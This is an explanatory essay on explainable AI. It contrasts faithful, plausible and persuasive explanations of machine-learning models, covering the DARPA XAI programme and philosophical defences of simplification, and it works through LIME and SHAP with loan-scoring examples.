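# Explainable AI: are its explanations accurate or merely persuasive?

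## What explainable AI is and what it was meant to achieve

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways of telling people why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. The system uses a trained model, a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted until its outputs match the recorded answers for many past examples reasonably well. To automate lending, a bank can train a model on old loan applications and their repayment records. Each application enters the model as input features, which are measured facts such as monthly income, the number of late payments and the debt ratio (here, the share of the applicant's available credit already in use). The output is a decision to approve or refuse the loan.

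Researchers call a model inherently interpretable if it is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Suppose a bank's model starts every loan applicant at 50 points, adds 2 for each $1,000 of monthly income, subtracts 1 for each percentage point of debt ratio above 30, subtracts 10 for each late payment, and approves anyone who reaches 40. An applicant with $4,000 a month, a debt ratio of 42 percent and one late payment gets 50 + 8 − 12 − 10 = 36 points, so the bank refuses the loan, and anyone can see why by adding up the points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, recommends models like this because their explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly report what the model computed.

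Now suppose the bank replaces the card with a neural network, which passes hundreds of features through many layers of intermediate quantities, each a weighted mixture of the ones before. The bank's staff can print every number in the network and still not know why this applicant failed. The network is a black box, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Secrecy has the same effect, so even the index card is a black box to an applicant if the bank keeps it in a safe. For the network, the bank can instead offer a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact for a model that is not itself readable, such as "Your debt ratio counted most against you." A separate procedure generates that sentence, and nothing guarantees that it matches the network's arithmetic.

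Models built with older techniques are not always easier to understand than those built with newer ones. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a points system with thousands of entries, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

### From expert systems to DARPA

The wish for AI that explains itself predates the systems that now need explaining. In the 1970s and 1980s the leading AI programs were expert systems, which reasoned with rules that specialists had written by hand. Mycin, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Its developers included this feature because doctors would not take a program's diagnosis on faith, according to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso,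 2004). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review that the US military funded, describes that first generation as largely an effort to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. Those explanations could describe something definite because people had written the program's rules.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, credits the abbreviation "XAI" to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. Their system was Full Spectrum Command, a computer game the US Army used to train infantry captains. Software controlled up to 200 soldiers and civilians, and after a mission the player could replay the action, click on a subordinate soldier and ask about the current behaviour of the soldier's platoon. The designers feared that without such answers, trainees would feel that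 their orders made no difference or would blame the software for their own mistakes.

The term became popular through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA formulated a programme under the name in 2015, funded research from 2017 and closed it in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme manager, David Gunning, launched it publicly in August 2016 with a briefing for prospective bidders. According to his slides, researchers were to build models that people could understand better while keeping high prediction accuracy, and users were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" those models (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The explanations were intended for end users who depend on a system's output, such as an analyst sifting video or an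 operator directing drones. Their questions included "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

Gunning proposed three technical routes: altering neural networks so that they learn features people can name, learning more structured models from the start, and inferring a readable model from the behaviour of any black-box model. He expected eight to twelve teams to pursue these routes, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, and one more team to work out the psychology of explanation.

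His plan for measuring success had five headings: user satisfaction (ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is), the user's mental model (whether the user can predict what the system will do), task performance, appropriate trust, and, for extra credit, whether users can find and correct errors. None of these measures directly compares the explanation with what the model computed. Users' correct predictions are indirect evidence that the two match, but high satisfaction ratings are hardly evidence of it at all.

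### What one DARPA team learned

One of the funded teams, led by the company Charles River Analytics, later described its difficulties in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team was studying a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game Amidar and appeared to dodge enemies at the last moment. They wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy; had the enemy been absent, it would have carried straight on", but their software produced nothing sensible. After much debugging, they began to suspect the network itself. When they removed enemies from the board or marked some patches as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for avoiding enemies or anything else. The explanation the team wanted would therefore have been false, even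 though it would have sounded right to anyone watching the game.

The team's final user study paired experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper that they could switch on or off. The researchers had planted faults that made the helper perform badly in about a third of the rounds. One fault made it stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants arrived with firm ideas of their own, which Druce and colleagues call "impressively wrong and surprisingly persistent". When the helper was just attacking the nearest enemy, players attributed its behavior to fear, tactics and a preference for big targets. Some gave up on the helper after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

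Explanations did help in the end. Participants who read them aloud and reflected on each one predicted the helper's failures better and scored higher, and some learned to lure enemies out of the fatal quarter. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. This was a success for the programme's idea, but under favourable conditions. The researchers had put the faults in themselves, so they knew what the right explanation was, whereas a bank using a neural network does not.

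### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The DARPA programme concentrated on end users. Other people want explanations too, and they want them for different purposes.

Developers want explanations that help them debug their models. Lipton retells a case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. An explanation helps developers find this kind of bug only if it shows the rule the model actually uses, rather than substituting one that is more medically plausible.

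For the loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, the goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lipton observes that it matters which cases a model gets right, not only how many. If the model errs only where the officer would also have erred, handing over the decision adds no errors, but if it gets wrong applications that any officer would judge correctly, a person should keep monitoring it.

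The refused applicant wants to contest the decision. Lipton argues that an explanation can support this only if it states its reasons as claims that could be false, and if there is some way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they prove false. He found little published research at the time that dealt with contesting decisions.

Regulators, courts and auditors want accountability, which usually concerns the whole model and everyone it is used to judge. Mueller and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Ed Felten, list four reasons an algorithm may trouble the public: it is secret, it is too complex to follow, it uses defensible information to reach unreasonable or discriminatory results, or nobody has shown that it is consistent with a legal or moral code. Explanation methods address complexity. They do not reveal trade secrets or make an unjust rule fair, however clearly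 they explain it.

Finally, scientists hope to use explanations to learn about the world. A model that predicts default well may have picked up a regularity that economists had missed. Lipton cautions that such models learn associations, and that the two variables in any association may share an unobserved cause, so an explanation can supply at most a hypothesis to test.

It is hard to say how often practitioners have each goal in mind, but one recent survey gives some indication. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents could choose several goals: 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to enhance trust, 18 were debugging and three mentioned compliance with regulations.

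A single explanation rarely serves all these people. The applicant with 36 points could truthfully be told, "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 12 points, more than any other factor." But if the late payment is a clerical error, removing it would raise the score to 46 and the bank would approve the loan. An explanation that names only the largest factor is faithful but incomplete, and it is useless for contesting the decision because it gives the applicant no reason to check the late payment.

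"You would have been approved with a debt ratio of 38 percent" is also true, and it gives the applicant something to do. But the applicant may use it to game the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in real credit scores by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. If this applicant owes $4,200 against a limit of $10,000, a new limit of $11,200 lowers the ratio to 37.5 percent and raises the score to 40.5. The bank then approves a borrower who is no better able to repay. The explanation has helped the applicant but made the model less accurate, and if many applicants follow it, the developers will have to retrain the model. Neither sentence helps a regulator who suspects that the bank refuses one ethnic group more often than another. The regulator would need to compare thousands of decisions across groups.

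### Two meanings of trust

The word "trust" appears in almost every statement of the field's purpose. It can refer to making people trust a system or to helping them judge whether they should, and these two goals can conflict.

An invented example shows the difference. Of 100 recommendations that reach the loan officer, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the officer accepts 76 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions (76 correct acceptances and 12 correct rejections). If explanations reassure the officer enough to accept every recommendation, acceptances rise from 84 to 100, which a bank could report as a gain in trust, but correct decisions fall from 88 to 80.

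Gunning's slides for DARPA refer to appropriate trust, as do Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites Gunning and Aha but gives the aim as increasing trust in learned models. A method could increase trust without making it appropriate. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues for calibrating trust rather than maximising it, and doubts that explanation is the main way to do so, since people may learn more from tests of how a model behaves than from an account of how it works.

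Lipton's essay had already distinguished three possible meanings of "trust." If trust means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is enough and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might provide that without serving any other purpose. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will still do well when real conditions and aims differ from those of its training, and in that case an explanation could be useful. Lipton also warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to placate their audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He added that people do this too, as when admissions officers cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify choices that in fact disguised discrimination.

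### Methods before objectives

Lipton saw the confusion over trust as one case of a general fault. Researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and their reasons for wanting interpretability differed and sometimes conflicted. In his view, people want interpretability when the score that a model is trained to improve leaves out something they care about, such as fairness or legality in hiring. An explanation method therefore needs a stated purpose before anyone can say whether it works, and he asked authors to name one and show that their method achieved it.

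Ten years on, Moshkovitz and colleagues find that most have not. They argue that the field worked in the wrong order, building methods before it had settled its objectives or how to judge success. They name four gaps: definitions of what an explanation is for, the properties it must have (usually including faithfulness), evaluation suited to a task and its users, and applications in which an explanation leads to action. Their evidence comes from 617 papers on explainability at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 percent proposed a new method, 11 percent contained any formal definition of what the explanation should achieve, and 11 percent included a study with users.

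The count may contain errors because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered the questions. The authors agreed with 88 percent of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The sample also omits conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Gaps as wide as 77 against 11 would remain even if the model had misread many papers, so it seems safe to conclude that the field mostly produces methods. But counting papers cannot establish the further claim that missing definitions are why explanations so rarely change what people do.

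One objection is that deep learning itself developed by trial and error, with theory lagging behind, and explanation research might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions measurably improved, whereas explanation research has none. Their own survey complicates this reply a little, since 26 of the 34 practitioners said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, which could be a signal of progress. But 15 of the 34 also said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

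## Faithful, plausible and persuasive explanations

Suppose the bank's neural network refuses an applicant, and the explanation software prints, "Your debt ratio counted most against you." The applicant may want to know whether the debt ratio really lowered the score more than anything else, or may just find that the sentence sounds right. An economist would ask whether people with high debt ratios default more often, and a lawyer would ask whether a high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse anyone. Settling one of these matters does not settle the others.

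Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A plausible explanation can therefore misreport what the model relied on or computed. The same explanation can also be more plausible to one reader than to another without being any more or less faithful.

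A persuasive explanation is one that someone has shaped to convince its reader or suit the reader's expectations, making it less faithful. A plausible explanation need not be persuasive in this sense. For the points card, "The late payment cost you 10 points" is both plausible and exactly true. Persuasion does not require bad intent either. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces misleading explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some researchers write "persuasiveness" where they themselves write "plausibility".

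Faithfulness, plausibility and persuasiveness are all different from truth about the world. If the network had refused the applicant because of a postcode, "Your postcode counted most against you" would be faithful even if postcodes had nothing to do with repayment. Conversely, heavy debt may lead to default but have played no part in this refusal.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, use "explanation" for the actual reasons behind a decision and "justification" for good reasons in its favour. The two coincide only when the actual reasons were also good ones. A program that sees one refusal and has no access to the network can still write a sensible defence of it, but that defence can only be a justification. Freiesleben and König grant that people often justify their own actions without knowing why they acted, but they see no reason to accept the same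 from explanation software.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

The contrast between describing a model and persuading a reader goes back to a short position paper, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017). For a given form of explanation, such as a decision tree (a chart of questions that leads to a verdict), a descriptive method produces the explanation with the highest fidelity, meaning that its outputs match the model's as closely as that form allows. A persuasive method accepts lower fidelity and often takes account of what users prefer or already know, which gives the designer more freedom over the explanation's length and structure.

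On this definition, ordinary simplification is a kind of persuasion, even when nobody means to mislead. Herman's example is a decision tree of depth 40, in which a case may pass through 40 questions before it reaches a verdict. A researcher who thinks this is too much for anyone to follow removes everything below depth 10. The shorter tree is easier to read, but it may give some applicants a different verdict from the original.

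The difference between a descriptive and a persuasive explanation can be small. Herman allows a form to include a size limit, such as "decision trees of depth less than 10". The best tree within that limit counts as descriptive, even if it matches the model hardly better than the cut-down tree does. A user deciding how far to rely on either tree needs its fidelity score rather than its label.

Herman worried mainly about how researchers choose between methods. People tend to trust and understand explanations that fit their expectations. If researchers test their methods on users, publish the ones that score well and then imitate the published ones, the field will gradually favour whatever users like, including explanations that agree with what they already believe. When those beliefs are wrong, users may rate an explanation highly because it resembles their mistake. The StarCraft players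 in the DARPA study who attributed the AI helper's behaviour to fear would presumably have given high ratings to a method that mentioned fear.

Herman was making a prediction and had no measurements to show that the drift had happened. Six years later, Freiesleben and König complained that some researchers were doing something very similar, fitting their methods to human intuition and presenting images that look compelling. They chose not to single out particular papers, so their complaint is the impression of two insiders and doesn't show how common the practice is.

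### How a designer trades faithfulness for agreement

Herman proposed two remedies. In the first, researchers would build the most faithful explanation they can and score it without asking users, and only then shorten or adapt it for its readers. The second is to include the user's expectations in the formula that the software minimises. Herman's version sums the squared differences between the explanation's predictions and the user's, then multiplies the total by a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation.

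An invented example shows what such a formula does. A designer has two candidate explanations of the loan network, each a short set of rules that predicts "approve" or "refuse". The fidelity error is the share of applications on which the rules and the network differ. Disagreement is the share on which the rules differ from what the loan officer expects. The designer picks the explanation with the lowest value of

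fidelity error + λ × disagreement,

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the designer sets.

| Explanation | Fidelity error | Disagreement | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The formula selects A at λ = 0.5 and B at λ = 1. The choice switches at λ = 2/3, where 0.05 + 0.40λ equals 0.25 + 0.10λ.

B's errors all fall on applications where the officer and the network disagree. The four figures are consistent only if the two disagree on exactly 35 applications in 100. A matches the network on all 35, and its five errors fall among the other 65. B matches the network on all 65 of those but on only 10 of the 35 disputed applications. On the remaining 25 it gives the officer's own answer, which hides the difference in cases where the officer could have learned something about the network.

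The officer sees only one explanation, without λ or the rejected alternative. If the designer raises λ from 0.6 to 0.7, the officer gets a different explanation of the same network, and will probably like it better. A note that the rules match the network in 75 cases out of 100 would help the officer, whereas the value of λ would be of little use.

Still, a written formula lets the designer control the trade-off, as Herman wanted. A team that keeps whichever method users rate highest also gives weight to agreement, but without choosing or recording how much.

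### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human opinion to assess faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation, they argue, so users who rate one can only be rating its plausibility. Whether plausibility should itself be a goal is a separate dispute. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may mistake it for the model's reasoning and act on it, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as possibly the worst case.

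They also deny that a useful explanation must be faithful, and give an imaginary system as a counterexample. It marks words in a text as important to the model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking markings, reject the silly ones and make better decisions, although the markings have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The example shows that better decisions do not prove an explanation is faithful. However, a real system could work this way only if it had some information about when the model was wrong, and it would be more honest to show users that information directly.

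Rudin recommends models described as "inherently interpretable", but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should check this claim with the same tests they apply to post-hoc explanations.

No post-hoc explanation is likely to pass a strict test of faithfulness. Because it is an approximation, it loses information and will depart from what the model does for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think the field has spent too much effort on finding such inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method may be faithful enough for a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable but not for one that answers questions, or for one group of similar inputs but not another.

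They left the exact measure for others to work out. An average can hide errors that are concentrated in one group. Explanation A above, for example, is wrong about five applications in 100. If all five come from self-employed people, who make up a tenth of applicants, then A is wrong about half of that group. A faithfulness grade is therefore informative only when it is reported with the cases it covers.

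### Three hard cases

An explanation can be faithful but useless, as a printout of every number in the network would be. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a less obvious example in two-part text classifiers, where a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But training could produce a selector that classifies the text itself and encodes the result in which words it highlights, for instance by highlighting the start of a review for "positive" and the end for "negative". The predictor would then need only the position of the highlights, while a reader would assume that the words mattered.

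To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the verdicts from the positions alone, without the words. On film reviews, where random guessing scores 50, it scored 69 for one classifier and 54 for another. The positions carried some information about the verdict, though they acknowledge this does not prove that the predictor used it. They concluded that faithfulness is not enough, and that an explanation must also work in the way its readers will assume it works. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which is about software for spotting fake reviews, uses the term "transparency gloss" for output that exposes a model's internals and gives a false sense of understanding without helping anyone do the task.

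A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation will reveal that reason. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Maps of the influential pixels highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers radiographers use to label left and right. The maps were faithful about the markers. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

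A map that highlighted only the lungs would have been more plausible, but it would have hidden the fault. A doctor could have defended one of the correct diagnoses by pointing to a cloudy area in the lung. That would have justified the diagnosis well but given a false explanation of how the network reached it.

Finally, an explanation can leave out most of what the model computed without misleading anyone. Everyday explanations routinely do this. In an example from *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024), someone argues for eating less beef because cattle emit methane. The speaker omits deforestation, which matters, and the electricity that runs the cattle fences, which hardly does. In many settings, listeners accept the answer without assuming it is complete. The bank could likewise tell an applicant, "Your debt ratio and your late payment decided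 this, and the other 200 features together moved your score by less than a point." If that is true, the applicant knows what was left out and how little it affected the score.

### The defence of simplification

Most post-hoc explanations leave things out and also represent the network as something it is not, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum. Critics therefore call them rationalisations. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) quotes Babic and colleagues, who compare them to "fool's gold" and say that they leave people with "ersatz understanding".

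Fleisher breaks the objection into three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the network, it sometimes gives a different output, and anything with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. He accepts the first two and rejects the third, because established scientific models have the same faults yet still give understanding. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats the molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the result, and a student who learns the law understands gases better. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation.

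Fleisher argues that idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp, signal that a factor does not matter by setting it to zero, and can make one pattern stand out by suppressing factors that do matter. For example, to explain why vampire bats feed unlucky neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bats form an infinite population and reproduce asexually. These assumptions are false, but they isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours.

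He finds the same advantages in LIME, a popular method that fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs on cases close to the one it is explaining. LIME tests only small changes, so it might show an applicant that slightly more income would have helped, while ignoring a drastic change that would have helped too. The applicant can probably act only on the small change. Páez (2020) argues similarly in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, borrowing the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods". Páez admits, though, that it remains controversial whether a false account can help someone understand why something happened, as the refused applicant wants to, rather than grasp a subject in general.

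People draw different conclusions from the comparison with science. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard simplified models as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. Trained professionals can use these models to predict what a system will do and how it might break, but it is harder to give them to other people as explanations. Fleisher claims only that explanation methods could give real understanding. He concedes that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, that some are easy to fool, and that successful uses may be rare for now.

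Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a good idealisation from a bad one. Her example of a bad one is a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farmers, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The ideal gas law is also false, but under the right conditions it distorts only what makes no difference to the result, whereas the distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible.

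Sullivan borrows this standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens and applies it to explanation methods. One test is to delete every feature the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. She judges that the leading methods often fall short, although she knew of no experiment that had used this exact test and argued from other known weaknesses.

Her standard is stricter than Fleisher's, since he allows a model to suppress factors that matter. She adopts it only as a working hypothesis, and the right standard may depend on what the reader wants to do. In the points card example, naming only the debt ratio helps an applicant who plans to pay off debt, but not one who could contest the late payment.

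The defence also assumes that the audience knows where the idealisation breaks down. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure. Most loan applicants have no comparable knowledge of LIME, so even a sound simplification will mislead them if they take it for a complete account. The danger grows when a developer can generate many explanations and show only the agreeable ones, a practice that Sullivan calls "explanation hacking". *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends that developers state which cases a simplified model covers, set a limit on the disagreement they will accept and disclose where the model is unreliable.

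### From the model to the world

A scientist who hopes to learn about a disease or the climate needs more than an account of the model. Oh and Jin argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation, however good they become, do not establish that the disease or the climate works as the explanation describes. Researchers check reliability by comparing the network's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison tests whether the network reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes in nature.

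The X-ray networks are the easy case, because their fault showed up at new hospitals. Oh and Jin then suppose that a network relies on patients' posture during the X-ray, and that posture correlates with the diagnosis in every hospital anyone can test. A network that relied on posture and one that relied on signs of disease would make identical predictions on all the available data, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would, but none is available. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions all patients the same way, and either would require them to already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

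The gap remains even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a child puts one coin in a jar on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and continues this way. One program calculates the total by adding up each day's coins. Another multiplies the number of days by the next whole number and halves the result. Both give 55 after ten days, and they will always agree. A faithful explanation of the first program also describes what the child did, but a faithful explanation of the second mentions multiplying and halving, which the child never did. Someone who has only the totals and one program can't tell whether its explanation is also true of the child, so if they believe it is, they can be right only by luck.

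One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that it has to share the structure of the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world. But the explanation only repeats what the model's designers already knew. The model may still work differently from nature at a finer level of detail than they specified.

Lipton allowed that an explanation could at least supply a hypothesis to test. Oh and Jin think even this depends on outside support, such as existing theory or the prospect of an experiment, and they do not say how much support would turn a hypothesis into a finding. Their argument does not affect the refused applicant, who is asking about the bank's network and needs only a faithful answer. But an economist who reads the same answer as a discovery about why people default still has to study borrowers to test it.

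## What the standard explanation methods report about a model

Software can explain a refusal to an applicant in several ways. It can score how much each feature contributed to the decision, which researchers call feature attribution, or it can name a change that would have reversed the decision. These explanations give different information, so two of them can disagree about the same network and both be correct.

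### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the weighted-sum method that Fleisher defends. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any classifier, so it only needs to supply inputs and observe the outputs (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

To explain how a network sorts a message by topic, LIME first represents the message as a list of the words it contains. It then makes thousands of copies with words deleted at random, runs each copy through the network and records the outputs. Finally, it fits a weighted sum to those outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

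Call the network f, the original input x and the simple model g. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term measures how badly g matches f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ lists which of the original words remain in each. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks towards zero as z gets further from x. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, which strictly limits g to K words.

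LIME outputs a list of up to K words, each with a positive or negative number. The list shows which words would move the classifier's output, and in which direction, if the message changed slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right about 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was exploiting a quirk of its data that could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

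LIME's explanation depends on which inputs count as near the applicant's. Suppose the bank network's score is flat for incomes between $3,500 and $4,500 a month and rises with income outside that range. For an applicant who earns $4,000, LIME will give income a weight close to zero if πₓ shrinks quickly with distance and a clearly positive weight if it shrinks slowly. Each sum can be the best fit for its neighbourhood, but the applicant will conclude from the first that income didn't matter and from the second that it did.

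LIME also generates the altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this because distant copies get little weight, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. In some cases, more sampling does not help. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal the reason, and if the network's output curves sharply even close to x, no weighted sum will fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g matches f on the altered copies and showing users the result.

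### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides up the gap between a model's output for one input and its average output. The method adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players. They join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the expected output when it joins. The credit depends on the order of joining, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

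φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the average output must sum to the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score must not fall. The theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen v, the function that assigns a value to each subset of features.

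Suppose that the three features on the points card vary independently and that applicants on average gain 10 points for income, lose 8 for their debt ratio and lose 5 for late payments, which gives an average score of 50 + 10 − 8 − 5 = 47. The refused applicant gained 8, lost 12 and lost 10, and finished on 36. SHAP reports the differences from the average, which are −2 for income, −4 for the debt ratio and −5 for the late payment. They add up to −11, the gap between the applicant's score and the average. The late payment counted most according to SHAP, but the card deducted more points for the debt ratio, 12 against 10. Both are correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average, while the card compares the applicant with someone who has no late payments and a debt ratio of 30 percent or less.

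An exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the number of sets doubles with every feature, exceeding a million at twenty features. Software therefore uses a sample of the sets. It also needs a rule for replacing the features treated as unknown, since most models cannot run with missing inputs.

### One model, two correct answers

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant who has a job and ignores everything else. The lender records two features, x₁ for having a job and x₂ for having a payslip, each either 0 or 1. The two features always have the same value, and half of all applicants have both a job and a payslip. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this function to show that feature relevance scores depend on how the software fills in the values of omitted features.

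For an applicant with a job and a payslip, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide among the features. The conditional method handles unknown features by averaging over applicants who match the known ones. Everyone with a payslip has a job, so knowing only about the payslip gives an expected output of 1. The interventional method fixes the known features and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any link between them. With the payslip fixed at 1, the job is still 0 or 1 equally often, so the expected output is 0.5.

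| Known features | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |
| Payslip | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional values, the first feature added contributes the full 0.5 and the second contributes nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a score of 0.25. With interventional values, the job contributes 0.5 in either order and the payslip contributes nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0.

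Whether a set of scores is faithful depends on what it is meant to measure. The conditional scores give credit to the payslip, which the model never reads, but they correctly measure what each feature reveals, since anyone who sees the payslip can predict the approval. The interventional scores correctly show what would change the output. Forging a payslip, for example, will not get an unemployed applicant a loan. Only the interventional scores faithfully describe what the model relied on, but the conditional scores mislead only a reader who takes 0.25 to mean "the model used your payslip".

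Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, which are hard to compute, and then approximated them by treating the features as independent, which produces interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional values. Whatever links jobs and payslips in the world, a program's inputs are the causes of its output, so the way to measure an input's influence is to set it and see how the output changes. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional values.

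The drawback of interventional values is that they require running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a job without a payslip. That does no harm here, but a network can behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data. Freiesleben and König point out that models trained on the same data, and equally accurate on test cases, disagree on such inputs. For most purposes, they would rather study a model on inputs where there is some reason to expect it to perform well. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional values in risk management for this reason, and another pair of researchers has catalogued four different "Shapley values" for explaining models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both interventional and conditional values.

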